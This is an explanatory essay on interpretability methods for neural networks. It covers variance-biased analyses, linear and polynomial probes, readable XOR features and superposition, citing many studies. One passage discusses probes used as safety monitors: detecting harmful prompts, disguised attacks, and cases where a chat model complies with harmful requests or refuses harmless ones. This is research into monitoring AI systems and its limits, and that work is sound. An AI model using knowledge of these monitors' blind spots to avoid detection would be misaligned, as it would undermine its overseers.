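A feature that explains 5% of the variance could in principle be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To check, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with the feature present and absent, then shifted the activations by positive or negative multiples of it. Shifting them along the easy bit's direction flipped the network's answer about that bit on every test input without changing its answers about the parity. Shifting them along the parity's direction did the reverse, except when the shift was extremely large. The parity needed a smaller shift because the activations for its two values were closer together.

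This check matters because information can be readable from the activations without affecting behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats "a decoder can recover the feature" and "changing the feature changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway" as claims that need separate evidence. Both claims held for the parity, even though it accounted for a small share of the variance.

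### How general is the bias?

In the plain networks that Lampinen and colleagues tested, greater depth widened the gap, while width made little difference. Tanh units gave a somewhat smaller gap than ReLU-like ones. The researchers also found the same general preference in the layer just before the output of small Transformers trained on letter sequences.

But plain networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly disables units during training, eventually developed a slight bias towards the hard feature. *Representation biases* says the usual bias generally persists under dropout, which is true of the Transformers but too broad for these plain networks.

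In image models, the direction of the bias depended on the architecture. When networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, although they too learned colour first. Adding other objects to the image reversed the ResNets' bias towards shape. An inspector therefore cannot assume that a feature's share of the variance reflects its complexity, or correct for the bias with a fixed formula.

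### What happens to methods that rank by variance

PCA is the clearest case. In the network with one easy bit and one parity, the first two principal components formed two clusters that matched the easy bit, and the parity had no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still output the easy bit perfectly, but its accuracy on the parity fell to chance. Accuracy on the parity recovered only when they kept at least four components. In networks with several easy bits, each additional easy bit moved the parity down one component in the ranking.

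A plot of the top components would therefore suggest that the network only copied a bit. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method, showed the parity more clearly when there was one easy bit, but with four easy bits the parity was hard to see there too.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In some tests, two networks that had learned the same parities scored as less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy features.

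Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar problem with *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at once. Their training penalizes squared reconstruction error. If a parity explains 5% of the variance, a reconstruction that omits it can still explain the other 95%. Lampinen and colleagues base this on the training objective rather than on an experiment with sparse autoencoders, but the arithmetic applies to any method that judges a reconstruction by variance.

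### Can analysing activations give complete understanding?

Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. *Representation biases* points out that the network in the main experiment has two outputs and a linear readout, so at most two directions in its 64-dimensional last hidden layer can affect its answers. A method that gave every direction equal weight would mostly examine the other 62 dimensions, which are irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

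Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a feature that these methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also override the effect of another, which makes the first look like the whole explanation. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a thorough description of behaviour instead. In their network, someone who knew about both outputs would notice that the dominant direction did not explain one of them. Such a description may be very hard to obtain for a system with a much larger range of behaviour.

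Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, so no simple probe can read the steps. This proves that an orderly computation does not need readable intermediate steps. The example is weak evidence about trained networks, because cryptographers design these schemes deliberately and the computations are too slow for many practical uses.

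### Decodable is not the same as dominant

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) distinguishes two measurements that people often conflate when discussing probing. *Forward R²* is the share of a feature's variation that a linear probe can predict from the activations. *Reverse R²* is the share of the activations' variation that a linear fit can predict from the feature. Lampinen and colleagues essentially measured reverse R².

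In the two-unit network, the XOR has a forward R² of 1 and a reverse R² of 1/3. If one unit equals the feature and 99 others have the same variance but are unrelated to it, the forward R² is still 1, but the reverse R² is only 0.01.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the distinction in a simulation. They drew two hidden numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed cosine functions, and trained a network to recover the numbers through a linear readout. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

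| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random, untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

An ordinary probe could not have distinguished these networks. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises the reverse value because it penalises the large readout weights needed to read a feature from a direction with little variance. The network can reduce this penalty by giving the feature more variance. The researchers set weight decay to 1, well above the values common in practice, so ordinary training may produce a smaller effect.

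Research on *neural collapse*, in which a trained network's activations shrink towards a few directions tied to its outputs, supports the same explanation. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found that when a network predicts n numbers, its last-layer activations collapse onto n principal components, but not without regularisation. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) gives a simplified derivation that splits the activations into a part the readout uses and a part it ignores. The ignored part cannot reduce the error but adds to the penalty, so weight decay removes it. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, observed the same collapse in layers below the last.

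If this process ran to completion in a network trained only on a parity, the parity would dominate the last layer. Networks trained for general purposes aren't pushed as strongly towards any one feature. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals in generated scenes. In one version of the model, forward R² was 0.88 but reverse R² was only 0.18. Larger DINOv3 models predicted the positions better, but the positions accounted for less of the variance in their activations.

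A feature with a low reverse value can still be important, because the measure gives little weight to features that are sparse or that lie along curved paths in activation space. The experiments also tested positions and similar properties, not parities. Wide random networks make smooth properties linearly readable without any training, so a probe that predicts position may reveal little about learning. By contrast, the counting argument for fixed features shows that 1,000 random units can explain on average at most about 5% of the variation in a parity of 3 bits among 50. If a linear probe on that many units accurately reads such a hidden parity on new inputs, the network has almost certainly learned it, however little of the activation variance it accounts for.

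## Do higher-order probes find what linear probes miss?

A probe that multiplies activations can read some properties that a linear probe misses completely, the simplest being XOR. But the probe does the multiplying, so its success may show only that the network represents the values being multiplied. Success is weaker evidence about the network when the probe is more flexible.

### Why the choice of coordinates should not matter

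Lee and Kondor consider two language models that give identical outputs on every input. Both models have the same number of final activations, and each multiplies them by a matrix to get a score for each token. Lee and Kondor prove that if neither the activations nor the matrix has redundant directions, one model's final activations must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If the last step also adds constants, the activations may differ by a shift as well, which makes the transformation *affine*.

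Suppose two models behave identically, but one has activations a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the other has activations u = a + b and v = a − b. Probes that can multiply two different activations but cannot square one can compute ab from the first model. They fail on the second, where ab = (u² − v²)/4 requires squares. This difference comes only from the choice of coordinates. A family of probes that contains every quadratic avoids the problem, because an affine change of coordinates turns any quadratic into another quadratic.

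Lee and Kondor proved that polynomials are the only solution among finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous functions, where every probe is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. If such a family is unaffected by affine changes and contains more than the zero function, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1.

Other functions, such as max(0, h), are ruled out. Shifting the coordinate gives max(0, h − 1), max(0, h − 2) and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list of functions can produce them all as weighted sums. Shifting h² only adds a multiple of h and a constant, so the list h², h and 1 is enough.

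The theorem allows other kinds of probe to be independent of coordinates. A small neural network with a fixed number of hidden units can absorb an affine change of coordinates into its first layer. It fails the theorem's other requirement because the sum of two such networks generally needs more units. In practice, though, neural-network probes can be much less stable than quadratic ones when the coordinates change. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes after each of 20 random changes of coordinates, using a compressed form of Pythia-70M's activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The standard deviation of AUROC across coordinate systems was 0.004 for a full quadratic probe and 0.19 for a neural network of matched size.

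The symmetry argument also covers only the final layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against extending other last-layer theorems to the middle layers, where researchers often probe. Polynomials are still a sensible choice there, but they lack the same proof.

### What each added degree can read

Lee and Kondor tested the hierarchy by spreading two random signs across 64 activations with a random affine map. A linear probe predicted the XOR of the signs with an accuracy of 0.501, and a quadratic probe with an accuracy of 1.000. More data would not have helped the linear probe, because every weighted sum of those activations is a weighted sum of the two signs plus a constant, which cannot represent their XOR.

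The tests of higher degrees used *circular N-parity*, which places 2N points evenly around a circle and gives them alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, a polynomial of degree N − 1 performed at chance, while one of degree N classified 98.5% to 99.5% of new points correctly. A polynomial of degree m changes sign at most 2m times around a circle, and alternating labels need 2N changes, so degree N − 1 is too low. Despite its name, the task has only two inputs, so it shows that each degree can matter but does not test a parity of N bits.

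Lee and Kondor then studied the activations of two Pythia models. They gave the models sentences stating whether each of three propositions, A, B and C, was true, and trained a linear probe for each proposition. All three probes were perfect. Next they tried to predict combinations of the propositions from the three probe scores. At all six layers they tested in each model, a linear formula predicted the three-way parity with an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48, a quadratic one with at most 0.68, and a cubic one with at least 0.999.

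That consistency should make an inspector cautious. The sentences didn't require the parity, so the models had no evident reason to compute it, and a cubic formula can produce it from any layer that holds A, B and C separately.

### Combining two linear readings

The same caution applies to Lee and Kondor's results on grammar. They tried to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number (both singular or both plural). They applied 30 linear probes for grammatical properties to each word, which gave 60 scores per subject-verb pair. The table shows the AUROC of three ways of combining the scores. The *rank-1* probe multiplies two weighted sums of the scores and adds a linear term.

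| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic probe can represent every rank-1 probe, but it did worse than the rank-1 probe on new pairs because it overfitted. It had 1,830 quadratic terms for 4,000 training pairs, and its AUROC on the training pairs was at least 0.995.

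Lee and Kondor always took the subject and the verb from different sentences so that the probes could not recognise particular sentences. The model therefore never processed the two words together and cannot have computed whether they agree. The gain of up to 20 points measures how well a quadratic probe combines the grammatical number of the subject with that of the verb, but does not show whether the model ever combines them.

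A test closer to safety monitoring used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released chat model. The model answered 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, once under strict instructions and once under instructions simply to be helpful. The task was to detect mismatches, where the model complied with a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. A mismatch is therefore the XOR of risk and refusal. A linear combination of a risk probe and a refusal probe had an AUROC of 0.906, and a rank-1 quadratic combination reached 0.976. The linear score was well above 0.5, probably because the four pairings of risk and refusal were not equally common.

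The linear probes for risk and refusal had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, so they had already detected both. The quadratic probe learned the rule for combining them, which someone who had thought of a mismatch between risk and refusal could have written by hand. The probe is a useful monitor that takes little compute, but this result is weak evidence that networks contain features that linear probes miss.

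For many properties, a quadratic probe is no more accurate than a linear one. A linear probe on Pythia-70M classified single words as singular or plural with an accuracy of 0.919, and a full quadratic probe had an accuracy of 0.917.

### The price of a full polynomial

A polynomial of degree ℓ in n activations has "n + ℓ choose ℓ" coefficients. For a layer with 4,096 activations, that gives:

| Degree | Coefficients |
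|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 |
| 2 | about 8.4 million |
| 3 | about 11.5 billion |
| 20 | about 8 × 10⁵³ |

Full quadratic probes take a lot of computation to train, even on small models. Lee and Kondor needed 38 seconds to train a linear probe on the 512 activations of Pythia-70M and 44 minutes to train a full quadratic one. On the 768 activations of Pythia-160M, the quadratic probe did not converge within their computing budget.

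The other constraint is data. Estimating 8.4 million coefficients takes millions of labelled examples, unless the inspector assumes something about the coefficients. With fewer examples, many quadratics fit the training set perfectly, and most fail on new inputs.

### Low-rank probes

A low-rank probe assumes that the property depends on only a few products. The rank-1 quadratic form is

f(h) = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + c,

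where h is the list of activations and v·h is a weighted sum of them. With 4,096 activations it has about 12,300 adjustable numbers instead of 8.4 million. XOR fits this form exactly, since v₁ can pick out one sign and v₂ the other.

The form also survives a change of coordinates, because each weighted sum becomes another weighted sum and the number of products stays the same. A probe limited to a few products of individual activations also needs fewer coefficients, but it does not survive such a change. Lee and Kondor fitted one with 50 products and then changed the coordinates. With the same 50 positions, its R² fell to about −18, far worse than always guessing the average.

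One synthetic task encoded the width and height of rectangles in 64 activations and used probes to predict the area, which is a single product of the two. The rank-1 probe had an R² of 0.984 with 196 parameters, while the full quadratic probe reached 1.000 with 2,145.

A probe with few coefficients can still be hard to fit. Fitting a full polynomial is a convex problem once the products have been calculated, but fitting a product of k weighted sums is much like training the PolyNet that Barak and colleagues used to study sparse parity. If the property is a parity of k directions with no lower-order signal, the probe has the same flat loss as a network learning that parity. A rank-1 probe of degree 20 on 4,096 activations would have only about 82,000 coefficients, but finding them could be infeasible. Even at degree 2, Lee and Kondor restarted the fitting from dozens of random points.

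Working with the scores of existing linear probes made the search easier. A full cubic in 60 scores has 39,711 coefficients, which is manageable. On agreement in Pythia-410M, a probe that used products of the raw activations reached an AUROC of only 0.723, against 0.955 for the rank-1 probe on scores. However, this method can find only combinations of properties that the inspector already has probes for.

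### How much extra degrees help on safety data

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested polynomials up to degree 5 as detectors of harmful prompts. Their *truncated polynomial classifiers* use a low-rank form in which each term of degree k is a power of one weighted sum of the activations, (u·h)^k. This form can still express the product of two different sums, p and q, because pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4. With 64 terms per degree, a degree-5 probe on 4,096 activations would have about one million coefficients.

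Training builds the polynomial classifier one degree at a time, starting with an ordinary linear probe. The probe's weights stay fixed while training adds quadratic terms, then cubic terms, and so on. A user can stop the evaluation at any degree, or compute higher terms only when the lower ones give an uncertain answer. In tests on Gemma 3, the second option often matched the full polynomial's performance with little more compute than the linear probe.

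Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 87,000 labelled prompts that includes many disguised attacks, and averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the separate test set, where 100 is perfect. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Model | Linear | Separate low-rank quadratic probe | Degree 5 | Gain of degree 5 over linear |
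|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The gains average between 0.01 and 0.34 points per added degree, across four degrees. Performance often did not improve when Oldfield and colleagues evaluated more terms, and on Llama the quadratic probe beat the polynomial of degree 5. Gains were larger for particular categories of harmful prompt, where accuracy on some models improved by up to 10%.

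Differences between data sets affected scores far more than the probes' degree did. The degree-5 probes scored between 97 and 98.5 on held-out prompts from the training collection, but 9 to 13 points lower on the test set. Most of their remaining errors therefore seem to come from unfamiliar prompts, and raising the degree does little to reduce those errors. Linear probes also already detect harmfulness well, so these results cannot show how often linear probes miss a property entirely.

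### Directions that a set of probes cannot see

A set of probes can also miss a property just because none of them points in its direction. In a layer with 5,120 activations, 11 linear probes cannot detect changes within a subspace of at least 5,109 dimensions.

Lee and Kondor showed the effect while transferring probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. They removed the sentiment probe from a set of 11 probes, most of which were for kinds of harmful content. The other ten captured only 0.1% of the sentiment direction's squared length. When the transfer used only what those ten probes measured, the sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.490 on Mistral, about chance. When it used all the activations, the AUROC was 0.972, so sentiment was readable in Mistral but missing from what the ten probes measured.

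An inspector can use this coverage measure as a warning that a set of probes does not extend to a new property, but the measure is imperfect. The other probes covered 17% of the direction for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), yet jailbreaking transferred better through them (AUROC 0.922) than through the full activations (0.669). The measure also needs a direction to compare with the set, and none is available for a property that nobody has thought to label.

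### When the probe does the work

The opposite danger is that a strong probe learns to compute the property on its own. As Steier (2026) recounts in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that flexible probes can score well even on random representations. They proposed *control tasks* as a safeguard. A researcher might assign every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a high score means the probe has enough capacity to learn the task by itself. The gap between the scores on the real and control tasks is more informative than the real score alone.

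Another parity is a better control for a suspected parity than arbitrary labels, which mainly test memorisation. A cubic probe can compute any three-bit parity directly from the raw inputs, without a network. If it recovers x₃x₇x₁₂ from a layer but recovers x₄x₈x₁₅ just as well, the probe is probably computing both parities itself from inputs that the layer preserves.

In Steier's own experiment, a flexible probe recovered information that a linear probe missed. Steier took six models that predict the properties of molecules and described each molecule's composition by its share of each element and its number of atoms. Steier then fitted a linear regression from composition to the activations, subtracted its predictions from the activations, and used probes to try to recover average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Ridge regression, a linear method, had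 an R² of about zero on all six models. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

For example, suppose x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and two activations equal x and x³. Subtracting each activation's best linear prediction based on x leaves zero for the first and x³ − 3.4x for the second.

| x | x³ | What remains of x³ |
|---|---|---|
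| −2 | −8 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.2 |

The remainder has zero correlation with x, so a linear probe finds nothing. But each value of x leaves a different remainder, so a decision tree can recover x exactly.

Steier calls the tree scores misleading and recommends linear probes for activations after this kind of subtraction. Linear probes are the right choice for measuring what a linear step can still read. Trees are the better test of whether the information is gone, because the subtraction left nonlinear traces of composition. Checking with a linear probe after removing a property's linear direction therefore doesn't show that the network lost the property.

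### Interventions do not remove the problem

Changing a feature and watching the output gives stronger evidence than decoding the feature, but only if the method for finding it has limits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. A reversible *alignment map* translates activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces one variable with its value from another input, translates the variables back into activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

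Most studies use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm perfectly, under assumptions they consider fairly weak. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complex map can then identify each input from its activations and assign it whatever values the algorithm needs, so the map does the computation instead of the network.

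Their experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". With nonlinear maps, randomly initialised language models matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of interventions, although they had learned nothing. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched it, although they could not do the task.

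The theorem is about alignment maps, but nonlinear probes have the same problem because there is no agreed limit on how complex they can be. However, the map complexity needed for a perfect match fell as training progressed, so reporting the simplest map or probe that works is more useful than reporting only the best score.

### What a positive result licenses

If a linear probe succeeds on new inputs, it shows that a later linear step could read the property from that layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property. When the property is a parity of independent inputs, success usually also shows that the network multiplied those inputs together.

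If a higher-degree probe succeeds, products of directions in the layer determine the property, but the network may hold only the factors. If a linear probe succeeds at a later layer, as it did for the three-cell XOR in Gray's Transformers, the network has combined the factors by then. If the product isn't linearly readable at any later layer, the evidence shows only that the factors are present. Success with an unrestricted probe shows little more than that the layer has kept enough information about the input to compute the property.

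### What a negative result licenses

When a linear probe fails, it shows only that one labelled property can't be read linearly at one layer, on inputs like those sampled. A linear probe may still succeed with a different label. Lee and colleagues' survey describes OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and which colour moves next, so a feature of order 2 under one description has order 1 under the other.

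If a full polynomial probe of degree ℓ fails despite ample data, that rules out any correlation between the property and a product of up to ℓ activations. The probe still cannot detect a parity of ℓ + 1 independent directions. Failure of a low-rank probe is weaker evidence, because the fitting may have missed a solution that exists. An inspector can estimate this risk by choosing a few directions in the same activations, using the sign of their product as an artificial label, and checking whether the same procedure finds it. If the procedure fails this test, its failure to find an unknown product is very weak evidence that none exists.

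## Do language models hold features that linear probes cannot read?

Language models probably hold some features that linear probes read poorly. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to show a naturally trained language model relying on a feature that linear probes read no better than chance at every layer. The best-known surprise was instead that linear probes could read XORs that a model had no evident reason to compute.

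### Two claims in one hypothesis

Much research on language models assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network stores features as directions in its activations. Lee and colleagues write that the term spread after a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Researchers later distinguished a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version is very hard to refute, but a single counterexample is enough to disprove the strong one.

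Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently. *Linear representation* means that the activations h are a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' values:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

*Linear accessibility* means that each feature also has a probe vector b whose weighted sum b·h is within a small error ε of the feature's value.

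The direction that stores a feature and the probe that reads it need not be the same vector. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. Linear probes can therefore read both features exactly, even though their directions are not orthogonal.

When there are more features than neurons, which is called *superposition*, a probe for one feature can no longer cancel all the others. It picks up a little of them, and the total error depends on how many are active at once. The table gives the number of neurons needed to store m features when at most k are active in any text. It omits constants that depend on the permitted error, and the last column assumes m = 1,000,000 and k = 20.

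| Kind of recovery | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, for every combination of active features | k log(m/k) | about 220 |
| Linear, for every combination | between k² log(m/k)/log k and k² log m | about 1,400 to 5,500 |
| Linear, for a typical combination | k log m | about 280 |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved the second. If the errors from k active features all have the same sign, each must be smaller than ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random directions among d neurons overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k². The lower bound shows that no other choice of vectors does much better. A similar bound holds for yes-or-no features, even if the probe can add a constant and apply a cutoff.

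The last row comes from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026). For a typical input, the errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k. Constant factors make the difference larger. With an error of at most 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula requires about 3,100 neurons in the example to succeed 99% of the time, while the construction by Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination, uses about 88,000. For comparison, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations.

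A layer could therefore store features that a nonlinear procedure recovers reliably but a linear probe does not. Vompa points out that Transformers can carry out such procedures, so language models could pack features more densely than linear methods can read. This argument is about capacity and doesn't show that any trained model packs features this way.

Even then, a linear probe would rarely perform at chance. If the features vary independently, a probe along a feature's own direction always correlates with it, because the other terms of the sum only add noise. For example, one neuron can store two rarely active features as their difference, z₁ − z₂. A ReLU unit recovers z₁ almost perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the best linear probe leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, which is still a correlation of about 0.7. A feature that linear probes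 miss completely has to violate the first claim, as XOR does when a layer stores a and b but not their product.

### XORs that the model did not need

In 2024 Marks expected language models to hold features that linear probes cannot read. A model might well store two unrelated properties as directions, but using another direction for their XOR seemed wasteful. *Compressed Computation* recounts that Marks instead found directions for XORs to be common.

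The main experiment used roughly 1,500 true and false statements about where cities are, together with their negations. Marks put the name "Alice" in front of half of them and "Bob" in front of the rest. After running all of them through Llama 2 13B, Marks fitted linear probes to the 5,120 activations of layer 14 at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements to fit the probes and the other 20% to test them. The three properties of each statement were whether the name was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true.

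For every XOR that Marks tried, a linear probe reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the test statements. This included the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which has no obvious use. In one variation, Marks took the negated and plain statements separately and subtracted each group's average activations. Linear probes could then no longer tell the two groups apart, but they could still read the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

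Others who tried it got weaker results. On a different model, one researcher's probes identified a name and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy each, but their XOR with at most 75%. Another researcher found that probes for XOR on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer. As with the cutoff rule for the opening XOR table, a probe can reach 75% just by computing "a or b", so scores up to that level are not evidence of a separate XOR direction.

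### Useful computation or by-product?

A little algebra shows why readable XORs are less strange than they look. Let a and b be signs, and take the average activations for each of their four combinations. Any four such averages fit the formula

h = c + a·u + b·v + ab·w,

where w is a quarter of h(+,+) − h(+,−) − h(−,+) + h(−,−). The vector w is zero only if changing a shifts the activations by exactly the same amount whatever b is. If w is not zero, it will almost certainly point out of the plane of u and v in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a linear probe can read the XOR along it unless noise hides it. What needs explaining is why w is large enough to read.

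One explanation raised in the discussion of Marks's results is interference. If the same attention head carries both properties to the final token, it may carry less of one when the other is present, and this alone makes w non-zero. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, that models compute many useful features that happen to correlate with "a and b". For example, it is useful to recognise someone with the first name Michael and the last name Jordan as a particular person. Each feature may give only a weak signal, but a probe can add up many of them.

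Other participants thought the XORs might be useful in themselves. A negated statement is true when the plain one is false, so the XOR of "not" with the truth of the plain statement would be useful to a model that judges truth. This doesn't explain the XOR of "Alice" and "not", unless the model computes many combinations early on because any of them might be useful in later layers.

To test whether XORs appear in any large network by chance, Marks shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of Llama 2 13B, repeated the probing, and concluded that chance was not the explanation. The test is not decisive. One reply suggested that a shuffled network may carry even the basic properties poorly to the final token, and another participant reported that XORs do become readable in small random networks with enough units.

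Whatever the cause, linear probes can't read the XOR of every combination of properties. N properties have 2^N multi-way XORs, and one reply used a theorem by Forster to show that reading all of them linearly takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. A layer with 5,120 activations therefore can't make every XOR of 25 properties readable. Linear probes must be unable to read most high-order XORs, but an XOR that the model doesn't need and never computes is not hidden structure.

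### A small network that gets XOR for free

*Compressed Computation* works through one mechanism in a toy network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which were active at a time. The network was trained to output the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs using 1,000 hidden ReLU units, and was not trained on XOR.

Training found a *dense* solution, in which every hidden unit contributes to every output. Each unit gives each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in a pattern that looks random. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, C has the negative weight on both, and B1 and B2 have one of each. With a small constant of 0.05, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, the classes respond as follows:

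| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column is AND and the last is XOR. Because the four classes respond in four independent ways, every yes-or-no function of the two inputs is a weighted sum of the classes' responses. A network whose task requires only ANDs therefore also makes XORs readable by a linear probe.

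Reading the XOR requires larger readout weights than reading a single input, as the earlier comparison indicated. By the paper's figures, the squared weights on the four classes add up to nearly six times as much for the XOR. Larger weights amplify the noise from the other inputs.

When the researcher froze the first layer at random values, the trained readout looked much the same. This favours the by-product explanation, since it suggests that mixing sparse features through many nonlinear units is enough. But the result depends on sparsity. With ten or more of the 100 inputs active, the network began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs. Llama is also much larger and has many layers, so the toy model shows a plausible cause of Marks's results, but not that it is the actual cause.

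### What readable XORs do to probes

When XORs are linearly readable, an inspector looking for a high-order feature can use an ordinary linear probe to find a combination that would otherwise require a quadratic one. But the probe's success is less informative, because the XOR may be a side effect that no later layer uses.

The more practical danger is that a probe generalises wrongly. As in the earlier example where v₂ was always 0, a probe cannot tell a from its XOR with b if b never varies in the training data. Suppose a represents whether a statement is true, and every training example has b = −1 because none contains "not". In the formula above, the signal for a is then u − w, so the probe learns that direction. When b is +1, the signal becomes u + w. If u and w are perpendicular, the strength of the probe's response falls from |u|² + |w|² to |u|² − |w|². If the XOR is as prominent as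 the feature (|w| = |u|), the response is zero and the probe performs at chance.

Probes usually do better than that, probably because XORs are less prominent. If w has a tenth of the variance of u, the probe keeps about 82% of its response. In Marks's data, "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. The usual penalty on large probe weights also helps, though *Compressed Computation* notes that penalising absolute rather than squared weights can sometimes favour the XOR.

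A truth probe that Marks fitted on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, but one fitted on plain statements transferred poorly to negated ones. We would expect these results if the model strongly represents the XOR of truth with "not", which is useful, and weakly represents the XOR of truth with the name.

Balancing the training examples across both values of b removes the problem for that b. But the inspector has to think of b first, and a language model stores many properties that could serve as b.

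### Circles, spirals and curves

Some features need more than one direction to represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle can't be separated this way because each constrains the other, whereas latitude and longitude might split into independent parts.

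Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate. When the models had to add a number of days or months to a starting day or month, intervening on the circle changed their answers as expected if they were calculating with it.

Linear probes can read a circular feature, even though it is not a single direction. The days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and two linear probes recover the two coordinates. A linear probe can also pick out Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points on the circle from the rest. Another can pick out the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. Engels and colleagues make the same distinction, and describe their features as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

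A linear probe can't exactly read a scattered set of days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday, from the circle alone. This is the same obstacle as in circular parity, but here the probe's user has made up the property. If the model needed that set, it would have to compute it, and a later layer might then make it readable.

Researchers have since reported more curved features. Lee and colleagues cite spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports many curved structures that affect the behaviour of a pretrained language model. Curved features are harder to recognise than single directions, but an inspector with labels can usually fit linear probes to the space that contains them.

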